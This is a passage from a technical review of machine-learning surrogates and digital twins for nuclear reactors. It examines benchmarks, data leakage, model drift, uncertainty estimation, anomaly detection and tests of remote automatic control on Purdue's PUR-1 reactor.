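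where the double bars mean the overall size of a field. Long forecasts are different, because small errors in a chaotic system grow until no method can predict its exact state. According to Wyder and colleagues, the score for these compares the strength of waves of different lengths in the predicted and true fields.

So far, Price and colleagues have published scores only for the molten salt reactor. Averaging these scores by type of task leads to different conclusions than the overall ranking does.

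| Method | Clean forecasts | Noisy data | Little data | New parameters | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyKoopman | 59.3 | 83.7 | 78.1 | 43.0 | 71.0 |
| Repeat the last state | 76.5 | 35.9 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 62.7 |
| Reservoir computing | 89.9 | 88.0 | −3.8 | 84.9 | 57.2 |
| SINDy | 59.1 | 42.1 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 55.5 |
| LSTM | 39.8 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| Moirai-2 | 78.7 | −15.5 | 70.8 | 94.0 | 47.2 |
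| DeepONet | 34.9 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 16.6 | 36.6 |

SINDy searches for simple equations that fit the data, LSTM is a recurrent neural network, and Moirai-2 is a general forecasting model pretrained on many other kinds of data. The negative averages come from failed tasks, each of which counts as −100.

PyKoopman ranks first mainly because of the two tasks in which the model must clean up data, where repeating a single state is bound to do badly. On the other ten tasks, all forecasts, Moirai-2 averages 76.7, repeating the last state 75.2 and PyKoopman 67.4. With new parameters, the benchmark's closest equivalent to unfamiliar plant conditions, PyKoopman scores less than half as much as repeating the last state. An engineer who chose a model for a twin by its overall rank could therefore pick one that forecasts poorly.

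The first scores also fall short of the planned blind test because the organisers ran the methods themselves. They tuned each method separately for each task and published no error bars, so a reader can't tell how much the scores would change if the models were retrained. They have not yet scored reconstruction of the whole reactor from a few sensors that measure one quantity, which is the task most relevant to a twin. A hidden test is still an improvement on the usual practice, and the results will be more informative once outside teams submit predictions.

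### Accidents that nobody has measured

Hidden test sets don't solve the shortage of real accident data. Serious accidents are rare, and companies won't damage power reactors to collect data, so researchers train accident-diagnosis models on simulators. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) cites the difficulty of obtaining real fault data as its reason for using a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor.

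The researchers simulated normal operation and three types of accident, with 20 rupture sizes for each. Every run started at full power, and every fault was in the same coolant loop, one of three in the plant, so the results don't show whether the method would recognise a rupture in another loop or at half power. More simulations could test those cases, but not whether a real accident would look like the simulated one.

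Some researchers draw stronger conclusions than tests on simulated data allow. *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Long-term Prediction Model for Fault Conditions* (2024) describes a model that forecasts plant readings after a steam pipe breaks. Its developers trained and validated it on simulated data, yet concluded that it is "suitable for practical application" in nuclear plants. Their results justify testing the model further, but not using it in a plant.

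Real data are scarce even for much milder problems. Deposits on fuel rods can collect boron, which absorbs neutrons and shifts power to another part of the core. To predict this shift, *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift* (2024) used records from Catawba Unit 1, a US power reactor. The operator, Duke Energy, supplied data from three fuel cycles. The researchers used two, which gave up to 2,352 data points, from 49 positions at 24 times in each cycle. The shift was significant in only one of the two cycles, so the researchers could not train the model on one affected cycle and test it on another.

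### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into training, such as when developers retrain a model until its test score improves. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that using test data to tune a model's settings can also inflate its scores this way.

Splitting related measurements at random between training and test sets causes a less obvious problem. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used the NRC's heat-flux measurements from 59 sources. The researchers split the data at random within each source, with 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing, because instruments had changed over the decades and they wanted every source represented. But if one laboratory's instruments read 5 per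 cent too high, a model can learn that error in training and score well by repeating it in the test. Withholding whole sources from training would test how well the model performs on data from other laboratories.

Plant records carry a greater risk of leakage between training and validation data because readings a second apart are nearly identical. In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) used a model that forecasts 10 seconds of readings from the previous 60, so two examples that start a second apart share almost all their data. To limit leakage, they divided the record into continuous blocks and left a gap of 70 examples between the training and validation data. Because each example covers 70 seconds, no reading appears in both.

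The effect of leakage depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examined 2,047 datasets from many fields and, in a separate experiment, 129 datasets ordered in time. Random splitting made almost no difference for most of the 129, but a substantial difference in those where the data drifted. Reactor records are likely to drift because fuel burns up and equipment wears.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of bearing faults, measured the effect directly by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. If the training set changes too, a lower score might only reflect less varied training data. Nuclear researchers could do the same with existing models with little extra work.

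Small test sets are a related weakness. *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) tested models of ring-shaped channels on 29 measurements, after checking that all of them lay within the region covered by the training data. The researchers disclosed both limits. Even if a model met its accuracy target on all 29 measurements, it could still miss that target in up to about 10 per cent of similar cases, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The test sets no limit on the failure rate under conditions outside the training data.

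### From a small rig to a power plant

Researchers can collect far more measurements from a small rig than from a power plant, but a rig can't reproduce every effect in the right proportion. Two ratios illustrate why:

Reynolds number = density × speed × width / viscosity

Froude number = speed² / (gravity × height).

The Reynolds number measures the water's momentum relative to its viscosity, and the Froude number measures its momentum relative to gravity. A one-tenth scale model using the same water needs ten times the plant's flow speed to match its Reynolds number, but only about a third of the plant's speed to match its Froude number. Designers therefore have to decide which effect matters more, and a network trained on the rig's raw readings will learn the resulting distortions along with the physics.

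Conditions in tests on bundles of fuel rods can be far from those in tests on single tubes. Furlong and colleagues put all the inputs on a common scale and measured the distance from each bundle test to the most similar tube test. The median distance was 0.69, compared with 0.024 between neighbouring tube tests.

The best model also changed with the size of the bundle. A hybrid of a network and the lookup table did best for bundles of 4 × 4 rods, with a median error of 13.4 per cent, while a network alone did best for 5 × 5 bundles, with a median error of 15.4 per cent. Fuel assemblies in large pressurised water reactors commonly have 17 × 17 positions, so these results don't show which model would do best in a power plant.

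### Models that age

A model that is accurate when installed can become less accurate as the plant changes. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) describes a network trained on four fuel cycles of data from a power plant. It predicts the readings of neutron detectors inside the core, so it could stand in for a failed detector or show when one needs calibrating. This is stronger evidence than most because the data come from a real plant. But the researchers warn that a new fuel design or a different way of controlling the reaction could change the data substantially, so good results over these four cycles don't guarantee good results after such a change.

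Lim, Lee and Bang measured this effect on an electrically heated loop in South Korea that imitates a pressurised water reactor. They trained seven types of model on normal operation, a power reduction and a simulated loss of electricity. They then tested the best one, a Fourier neural operator, on two new transients without further training. For one, they added a heat pipe to the equipment to remove extra heat. The other followed a schedule of power and flow that was not in the training data.

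The frozen model's average error was 2.91 on the original records and 7.06 on the new transients. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the change, because the model had trained on the original records. Both figures average errors in temperature, pressure and flow over 77 signals, so they have no clear unit, and signals with large numerical values count the most. An engineer would need the error for each signal to know which forecasts had become unusable.

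The researchers then let the system replace its own model. Five language-model agents reviewed the errors at every step and suggested what to retrain. Under fixed rules, a new model could take over only if it reduced the average error without making the largest errors worse. If it later produced invalid numbers or too many values outside physical bounds, the system returned to the previous model. This lowered the average error to 5.72, compared with 6.54 for fixed rules without agents. Two transients with three repeats each are too few to attribute the difference to the agents.

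On the original records, the final models had an average error of 1.96, compared with 2.91 for the frozen model. This is reassuring because a retrained network can lose accuracy on conditions it used to handle well. However, the retraining data included those records, so the result doesn't show how the final models would handle a third unfamiliar transient.

Retraining also makes earlier validation out of date. Over six runs, each lasting less than an hour, the system replaced its model 13 times, always with a different type of network from the original. After smaller updates, it checked the adjusted model on 16 samples. If an update caused serious errors in 5 per cent of conditions, a check on 16 independent samples would miss them 44 per cent of the time. A plant's engineers could keep a fixed library of past transients, never use it for training, and test every new model on it before use.

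Conventional reactor equipment changes much more slowly than a frequently retrained model. When Purdue replaced its reactor's protection and control systems, the NRC licence required verification, validation and acceptance tests before the reactor could run again. Such requirements make frequent retraining hard to fit into normal nuclear practice, although a model that only displays information may not need such strict checks.

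### Do physics codes have the same problems?

A defender of machine learning could reply that physics codes have never been tested at full scale for every accident either. These codes also contain constants that engineers fitted to small experiments, and their results depend on the user. In Reuters Events' *Simulations help drive innovation, but real-world data still key for nuclear*, Dave Kropaczek of Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that two analysts using the same code on a complicated new design often get different answers.

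Furlong and colleagues describe one fitted constant, the coefficient that subchannel codes use for how strongly water mixes between neighbouring channels. A 1982 report recommended 0.02 for all rod bundles because that value gave the best predictions of critical heat flux with one particular formula. For one test bundle, the calibrated value is 0.0044. The recommended coefficient may therefore partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the calculation, and using it with a different formula could make the results worse.

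The heat-flux tests allow a direct comparison between old and new methods. Moving from tubes to rod bundles doubled the lookup table's median error and removed nearly all the advantage of the machine-learning model that had been best on tubes. But the best model on bundles still had a lower error (15.5 per cent) than W-3, a conventional formula developed for bundles (24.5 per cent). Models that learn from measurements therefore lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but so do the methods they would replace, and some of the models remain more accurate.

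The reply that physics codes are imperfect is much weaker for a surrogate that learns from one, because the surrogate adds its own errors to the code's. Unless the two sets of errors happen to cancel, the code's flaws make the surrogate's results less certain.

Physics codes also have an advantage over neural networks when conditions change. The codes balance mass and energy whatever the inputs, while the network in Idaho's MAGNET test predicted physically impossible temperatures when the heating changed. If a plant switches to a new fuel, engineers can enter its composition into a code, but a network trained on the old fuel may need new data. The advantage is greatest in modelling neutrons, whose behaviour the codes predict well. Hussein Khalil of Argonne told Reuters Events that the behaviour of fuel and other materials is much harder to calculate from basic physics.

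Engineers can remove the error the surrogate adds by running the full code for the few cases that matter most, such as those closest to a safety limit. This is practical for maintenance planning or a licence application, but not for a control loop that must respond within one second.

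## Can a twin tell when it is wrong?

Validation measures a model's error on past cases, but an operator also needs to know how large the error in the current prediction may be, often for a quantity that no sensor measures. Several methods estimate this error, but they are least reliable in conditions unlike the data used to develop them, where a warning would matter most.

### How errors enter a prediction

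Suppose a twin estimates a fuel temperature by feeding the measured power and flow into a surrogate. If x stands for the true inputs and x̂ for the values the twin uses, the error is

reality(x) − surrogate(x̂) = [reality(x) − code(x)] + [code(x) − code(x̂)] + [code(x̂) − surrogate(x̂)].

The brackets contain the physics code's error, the effect of wrong inputs and the surrogate's error. Sensor errors and poorly known constants, such as the conductivity of the fuel, enter through x̂. Sensor errors also affect checks of the estimate against a measurement, because the measurement is itself slightly wrong. Conditions outside the training range can make the surrogate's error much larger, and often the code's error too, but they don't add another term.

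If the three errors are independent, with standard deviations of 10, 6 and 3 °C, the total standard deviation is √(10² + 6² + 3²) = 12.0 °C. Leaving out the surrogate's 3 °C would lower the total only to 11.7 °C. But if a pump fails and the surrogate's error grows to 30 °C, the total becomes 32 °C, and a twin that still displays 12 °C badly understates its uncertainty.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) trace a machine-learning model's error to noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable model design and the randomness of training. These causes are hard to separate, so developers usually estimate their combined effect. Wu and colleagues also found that most nuclear studies that used a surrogate to estimate a physics code's uncertainty ignored the surrogate's own error,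 especially when the surrogate was a neural network.

### Bayesian calibration

Bayesian calibration reduces the error from poorly known inputs. It is also called inverse uncertainty quantification, because it works backwards from measured outputs to the inputs that could have produced them. For inputs θ and measurements D,

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ).

The prior p(θ) describes what engineers believed about the inputs θ before seeing the measurements D. The likelihood p(D | θ) is high when the code, run with θ, comes close to the measurements. Combining the two gives the posterior, a range of plausible inputs with a probability for each. Engineers can run the code across that range to get a range of forecasts.

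The likelihood depends on how large a mismatch the engineers consider normal. Suppose a thermometer has a standard error of 1 °C, and the code's prediction for a certain θ differs from its reading by 4 °C. If the engineers assume the code is perfect, that θ is 0.0003 times as likely as one that matches exactly. If they allow the code a standard error of 3.8 °C, it is 0.60 times as likely. Ignoring the code's error therefore makes the calibrated inputs look far more certain than they are.

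Calibration may take thousands of code runs. *Posterior-Guided Adaptive Surrogate Refinement for Efficient Bayesian Calibration* (Yao, Yee and Lien, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer and tests it on NACIE, a loop in which a heater makes liquid lead-bismuth circulate naturally. The data were three temperatures and the flow rate, recorded over five and a half hours. The unknowns were the error in the heater's power, the loop's resistance to flow, the heat lost to the surroundings and the conductivity of a powder-filled gap in the heat exchanger. A further unknown, f, represented the code's own error as a fraction of its prediction and was estimated at about 1.3 per cent.

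The method starts with 32 code runs spread across the prior ranges. It compresses the results into a few patterns, fits a Gaussian process to the amplitude of each, and uses this surrogate for a first calibration. It then adds 16 runs, mostly at inputs that look plausible after the first calibration but for which the surrogate's predictions are still uncertain. A quarter of the new runs go elsewhere, in case the first calibration was misleading. The cycle repeats until the posterior stops changing.

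This took 288 runs, or 9.6 hours of computing. A surrogate trained on a fixed set of 1,024 runs took 34 hours, and calibration with the code itself took about 10,000 runs, or 333 hours. The average value of each physical input was within a tenth of a standard deviation of the value found with the code itself, so the method gave nearly the same answer in about 3 per cent of the computing time.

The estimated uncertainty was less accurate. The standard deviations were 5 to 9 per cent too small for three of the four physical inputs and 4 per cent too large for the fourth. The fixed surrogate gave standard deviations that were too small for the same three inputs, so the choice of runs is probably not the main cause of the underestimates. The errors are modest, but standard deviations that are too small make the twin's estimates look more certain than they are.

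The measurements also left some inputs poorly known. Calibration reduced the standard deviation of the heater's power error only from 1.44 to 1.24 kilowatts. Heat loss and gap conductivity could compensate for each other, so many pairs of values fitted the data equally well. A twin calibrated this way could forecast temperatures accurately without showing an operator whether the insulation or the heat exchanger had deteriorated.

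Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one transient. Their independent check used a thermometer left out of the calibration, but it recorded the same transient. They also kept one reading in every 30 and treated those readings as independent. Any remaining correlation would make the posterior too narrow. In an extreme case, 100 readings that all share one error contain no more information than one, but treating them as independent would make the standard deviation ten times too small.

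### Uncertainty from neural networks

An ordinary neural network returns a prediction with no indication of its accuracy. Developers can add one by training an *ensemble* of networks from different random starting points, each of which predicts a value and a variance. The total variance is

average of the networks' variances + variance of their predicted values.

If three networks predict 598, 600 and 602 °C, each with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the total variance is 9 from the networks' own uncertainty plus 2.7 from the spread of their predictions, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 °C. Networks trained on the same data tend to differ more where those data are sparse, so a wide spread can reveal a gap in the data. But the networks can all make the same mistake, because they share training data and often a design.

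*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. It switches off a random set of neurons, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times to get a spread of predictions. The spread depends partly on the share of neurons switched off, which the developer chooses. A *Bayesian neural network* gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Computing these distributions exactly is impractical, so developers approximate them.

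Wu and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data whose noise was ten times as large in the middle of the range as at the ends. The ensemble's uncertainty band followed this change closely, and the Bayesian network's followed it slightly. Dropout gave a band of nearly constant width, which was too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle.

Wu and colleagues then used measured neutron profiles from the SAFARI-1 reactor. All three methods predicted the profiles well, but ensembles gave the narrowest 95 per cent intervals and dropout the widest. They consider dropout the most cautious and warn that ensembles may understate the uncertainty. This is plausible, but they didn't report how many measurements fell inside each interval, so readers can't tell which intervals were the right width. The control rod positions in the data also covered only about 100 of a possible 600 millimetres,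 so even good intervals within that range would be weak evidence of good intervals outside it.

Accident studies have a similar limit. *Bayesian optimized deep ensemble for uncertainty quantification of deep neural networks* (2024) trained 20 networks on a simulated loss of flow in a sodium-cooled reactor. An automated search for each network's settings cut the average validation error to about a fifth of a hand-tuned ensemble's. But the final test used 0.5 per cent of the data, or about 15 of 3,000 moments, all from the same simulated accident, so it can't show whether the ensemble's uncertainty would grow in a different one.

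*Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne, 2026) gives more detailed results on calibration. Cross sections measure how likely a nucleus is to react with a neutron. Their effective values change when strong absorption uses up the neutrons at certain energies, an effect called self-shielding. The team had already trained networks to predict this change in a fuel pin. They kept those networks unchanged and trained new ones to predict the first networks' errors.

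To check the predicted errors, Nichols and colleagues divided the actual errors by them. The ratios should have a standard deviation of 1. Where the original network's error was larger than the random noise in the simulated training data, the standard deviation was between 1.02 and 1.08, so the predicted errors were about the right size. Where the noise was larger, it fell to 0.43 for the most accurate network, so the predicted errors were more than twice as large as they should have been. About 95 per cent of that network's outputs were in this second group. Nichols and colleagues attribute the problem to the simulation code, which overstated its own noise. Overstating the error is safer than understating it, but the result shows that an error estimate can be only as accurate as the uncertainties in its training data.

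### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other distribution. It works with any model. Suppose a surrogate predicts coolant temperature, and its developers hold back 19 cases from training:

1. They run the surrogate on the 19 cases and record the size of each error.
2. They rank the errors. Suppose the largest is 4.1 °C.
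3. For a new case, they take the surrogate's prediction, say 312 °C, and add and subtract 4.1 °C.

The interval from 307.9 to 316.1 °C has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value if the new case resembles the 19 held-back cases. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 errors, so it is the largest only one time in 20. In general, with n held-back errors, the interval is set by the one ranked 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

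The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 cases the developers might have drawn. If the set they drew contains only easy cases, the interval will be too narrow. The chance that the interval covers less than 90 per cent of future cases is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. A larger set reduces this risk.

Coverage is also an average over new cases, so good coverage of easy cases can hide poor coverage of hard ones. Nichols and colleagues found that their basic intervals covered too many of the weakly self-shielded cases and too few of the strongly shielded ones. Calibrating each group separately corrected this. But a 95 per cent interval puts no limit on the size of the other 5 per cent of errors. Even with separate calibration, the most accurate network's worst prediction missed by about 195 times the half-width of its interval. This was one of more than four million test predictions,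 and the intervals were narrow, so the error may not have been large in absolute terms.

The argument depends on the new case being *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, which means that any of the 20 could equally well have been the new one. An accident breaks this assumption. If the 19 errors came from steady operation at full power and a pump then stops, the surrogate's error could be any size. The 95 per cent figure would no longer apply, but the interval on the operator's screen would look the same. Developers could calibrate on simulated accidents instead, but the interval would then cover the simulation code's output, and only for accidents like those they simulated.

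### Correcting a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process gives a prediction interval, but the interval's width depends on the assumed kernel. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to correct the interval. The method leaves out one training run at a time, predicts it from the others, and divides the error by the Gaussian process's standard deviation at that point, or by a power of it. It then ranks these ratios and uses them to scale the standard deviation for a new prediction. The interval is therefore still wider where the Gaussian process's standard deviation is larger.

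The basic version guarantees only 90 per cent coverage when the target is 95 per cent. A more conservative version, which uses the highest and lowest of all the leave-one-out predictions, guarantees 95 per cent.

Jaber and colleagues tried both on EDF's clogging code, with 800 runs for training and 200 for testing. The kernels below reflect different assumptions about how smooth the code's response is.

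| Intervals with a 95% target | Q² | Test runs covered (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, roughest kernel | 0.990 | 97.5 | 5.62 |
| Gaussian process, intermediate kernel | 0.996 | 94.0 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian process, smoothest kernel | 0.997 | 88.5 | 1.94 |
| Smoothest kernel, cautious conformal version | 0.997 | 95.5 | 2.18 |

The surrogate with the most accurate predictions had the least reliable intervals, which missed 23 of the 200 test runs when about 10 misses were expected. A Q² close to 1 is therefore not evidence that a surrogate's stated uncertainty is right. The cautious conformal version reduced the misses to nine, with intervals only 12 per cent wider. With the same kernel, the basic conformal version covered 90.5 to 92.5 per cent of the test runs, depending on the power used, which meets its guarantee but falls short of the 95 per cent target.

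This is a clear improvement and takes a moderate amount of extra computation, since the surrogate has to be refitted once for each training run. Jaber and colleagues describe EDF's framework for its clogging twin, which includes conformal prediction as a check on the surrogates. However, the intervals cover the clogging code's output, not the deposits in a real steam generator.

### The 95/95 rule

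Safety analysts often have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes stay below a limit. To do this, they run a simulation code n times, drawing its uncertain inputs at random for each run, and take the highest result, such as the highest cladding temperature.

This result is too low only if all n runs happened to fall among the lowest 95 per cent of outcomes. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, so the confidence is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 58 runs it is 0.949, just short of the target. With 59 runs it is

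1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951.

The number doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of their distributions, which makes the rule practical for slow codes. The same formula applies to the 19 errors in the conformal example. They give an interval that covers 95 per cent of cases on average, but the confidence that this particular interval covers at least 95 per cent is only 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent.

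Suppose a surrogate calculates 59 temperatures, the highest of which is 1,100 °C. The 95/95 statement is then true of the surrogate's output but not necessarily of the code's. If the surrogate underestimates peak temperatures by 50 °C, the corresponding figure for the code is 1,150 °C. Running the surrogate more times would make its limit more precise but would not correct this error.

Analysts could allow for error in the surrogate by comparing the surrogate with the code in 59 new random cases and adding the largest underestimate to the surrogate's limit. But the 5 per cent of cases above the surrogate's limit and the 5 per cent with a larger underestimate may be different cases, so the analysts can be sure of covering only 90 per cent of outcomes, not 95. The limit and the allowance also each have up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, which reduces the guaranteed confidence from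 95 to 90 per cent.

Because the surrogate is fast, analysts can recover most of this loss. With enough surrogate runs, they can be almost certain of finding a limit that covers 99.9 per cent of its outputs. The allowance then has to cover 95.1 per cent of cases, which takes 60 comparisons with the code. But 59 code runs would have given the limit directly, without training a surrogate. A surrogate checked this way therefore saves no code runs if analysts need only one limit. It is more useful when they have many questions, such as which inputs matter most.

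Even 59 runs of the full code don't account for errors in the code's physics or in the analysts' choice of input ranges.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

None of these intervals is guaranteed to hold in unfamiliar conditions, so a twin also needs a way to detect such conditions. Checking that each input is within its training range is easy, but Furlong and colleagues' rod-bundle tests showed that it is not enough.

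Another option is to raise an alarm when the model's own uncertainty is high. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) found this unreliable on its own, because a twin's uncertainty estimate could be too low in conditions it had not been trained on. It worked better to add the *reconstruction error*, which measures how badly a network trained to compress and rebuild normal readings rebuilds a new one. A reading with a large error is probably unusual. The study involved robots, but the same weakness could affect any twin whose uncertainty estimate comes from the same training data as its predictions.

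Every such detector needs an alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more real problems but causes more false alarms. Missed problems can allow dangerous operation to continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the warnings (*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that learns by trial and error, reports a more informative measure, the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of anomalies.

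*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a detector for falsified reactor sensor data, as in a cyber attack. The detector was 93 per cent accurate on recordings that contained false data and raised false alarms on less than 1 per cent of the normal data. It always caught the attack once the falsified power began to drop, but had difficulty detecting it when the false data began, unless there was a sudden jump.

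These are good results for detecting an attack, but a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could still be too high for a control room. If the rate applies to each second of data, it would mean 864 false alarms a day. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of them but delay a real warning. The 93 per cent figure does not measure how often the detector would notice an unfamiliar plant condition, such as a partly blocked coolant channel. A detector would miss a blockage that left all the sensors it relied on reading normal.

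These detectors would also miss an error in the physics code under familiar conditions. The inputs would look normal and the surrogate would match the code, so only a comparison with new measurements could expose the error.

Developers could test a detector more convincingly by keeping whole types of event out of its design. For example, they might tune it on pump failures and leaks, then test it on valve faults. By the calculation behind the 95/95 rule, the detector would have to catch all of 59 independent events to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Different versions of the same pump failure would not count as independent events.

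## What protects the plant if a twin that advises or controls is wrong?

A twin's error estimates and alarms are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, so a plant needs protection that doesn't depend on the twin. How much protection it needs depends on what the twin's output can change and how quickly someone would notice a mistake.

### Advice on maintenance and operation

The next inspection can reveal that a maintenance forecast was wrong, unless planners cancel the inspection because of the forecast. A twin that replaces inspections therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only helps schedule them.

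Wrong advice can affect the core within minutes if an operator acts on it. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* describes a tool called OAPS that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations for load-following (adjusting a reactor's power to match electricity demand).

Some mistakes would stay hidden for hours. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) models load-following with a controller that plans 30 minutes ahead, while a human operator adds or dilutes boron. Iodine and xenon hardly change in 30 minutes because they take hours to respond. If advice were based only on that period, an operator could follow it, see good results for half an hour, and face an unexpected build-up of xenon later in the shift.

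Operators may also check advice less carefully as they come to trust it, so a more accurate twin could lead to more wrong actions. For example, if 1 per cent of a twin's recommendations are wrong and an operator who checks them all catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, the operator accepts one wrong recommendation in every 1,000. If a better model cuts the mistakes to 0.2 per cent but the operator checks only one recommendation in five, still catching 90 per cent of the mistakes in those, the figure rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

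Purdue's interface shows the predicted consequences of actions alongside its recommendations, so the operator can check the recommendations against the predictions. But if the same faulty model produced both, they will match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### Two ways to control power automatically

Theos and colleagues describe several automatic controllers for the extra rod in PUR-1's pool. The simplest is a *proportional–integral–derivative* (PID) controller, which calculates its command from the gap e between the target power and the measured power:

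command = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt.

The three terms respond to the present gap, the accumulated gap and its rate of change, and the constants K set how strongly each term responds. The formula contains no model of the reactor, so an error in a twin can affect the command only if the twin supplies the measurement or the target.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) depends much more on the twin. It forecasts how power would respond to different rod movements and chooses the best sequence. It then makes the first movement, takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation. A typical version minimises

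Σ (predicted power − target)² + w Σ (rod movement)²,

where w sets the penalty for moving the rod. Purdue's version also has limits on reactor power, reactivity and the rate at which power may change. It estimates the reactor's present state from a recent window of measurements, a method called moving horizon estimation.

Those limits apply to the predicted power. If the limit were 10 kilowatts and the model's predictions were 8 per cent too low, the controller could accept a rod movement that was predicted to produce 9.9 kilowatts but would actually produce about 10.8. The next measurement would reveal the error, but only after the rod had moved.

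### Purdue's remote control test

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois announced that they had adjusted PUR-1's power remotely and automatically in real time. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the system linked supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The laboratory presents the power adjustment as a first but doesn't say whether it means in the United States or worldwide. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) describes it as a first for the United States.

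The system moved an auxiliary control rod, presumably the testbed rod that Theos and colleagues describe. The team used it from Idaho to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, and nobody at the reactor had to move a control rod by hand. The test demonstrated fine adjustment, which is much easier than a startup or a large change in power.

The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. In the design Theos and colleagues describe, the twin's commands can reach only the testbed, so a wrong command could not have moved the ordinary control rods. The laboratory doesn't say in its account whether a person had to approve each movement, and it gives no numerical limits for the rod or the power.

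The team began with an ordinary automatic control loop and then added reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control strategy by trial and error. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says the learning model simulated the reactor's physics, but the laboratory says the model ran inside separate simulation software. The difference matters because a wrong simulation and a badly trained controller are different faults and need different checks.

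The commands passed through a cloud connection to the PUR-1 twin, but the laboratory doesn't explain how much the twin's forecasts determined them. It also doesn't compare the learned controller with the simpler loop. The test is good evidence that a distant computer can adjust a real chain reaction, which MAGNET could not test because it used electric heaters. The team reported no tests with deliberate errors, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen if the twin were wrong.

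### When data packets are lost

A remote controller also has to handle missing data. Suppose the power target rises by 100 watts just as the readings stop, and a PID controller keeps using the last reading. The calculated gap between target and power stays at 100 watts even as the actual power rises, so the integral term keeps growing and the controller keeps adding reactivity.

Holding the rod in place isn't necessarily safe either, because power can keep rising. If the rod has just added 0.00064 of reactivity when the readings stop, PUR-1's power would rise by about two-thirds in 30 seconds, ignoring the effect of temperature.

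Theos and colleagues' Kalman filter can give the PID controller estimates in place of the missing readings. The filter's model includes the rod's effect, so it would predict this rise. An MPC controller can likewise continue with its own forecasts. But if the reactivity came from something outside the model, such as a sample that had shifted in the core, both the filter and the MPC controller would predict steady power while the real power climbed.

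Theos and colleagues plot the two controllers' behaviour during bursts of packet loss while the target changes. Bursts are the right test because real losses tend to occur together. If 1 per cent of packets were lost independently, ten in a row would almost never be lost, but a broken link loses them all. The paper doesn't give the resulting errors in power or the longest outage each controller can tolerate. Dahm and colleagues cover predictive control during communication failures in a separate 2026 paper.

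### Learned controllers in simulators

Researchers have studied neural-network control of reactors since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). North Carolina State University developed a "nearly autonomous management and control system", which Lin and colleagues described in 2021. Theos and colleagues credit the system with diagnosis, forecasting and uncertainty estimates, but with none of their four requirements for a live, two-way connection to a reactor.

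Argonne's *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a system that keeps a simulated 320-megawatt reactor within set limits during routine changes in power. The system combines a model learned from data with conventional controllers, and uses a Kalman filter to estimate quantities that instruments can't measure. Operators can change the limits, which is useful when the plant's condition changes, but the system would also enforce a mistaken limit.

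More recent studies give learning a larger role. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to control a simulated Holos-Quad microreactor. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) calls the work a step towards a twin that drives the plant's actions. ISNPS, a research institute at the University of New Mexico, put trained networks into an industrial controller and tested it on a twin of a sodium-cooled microreactor. During a simulated startup, the controller's rod positions were within 0.7 per cent of their targets.

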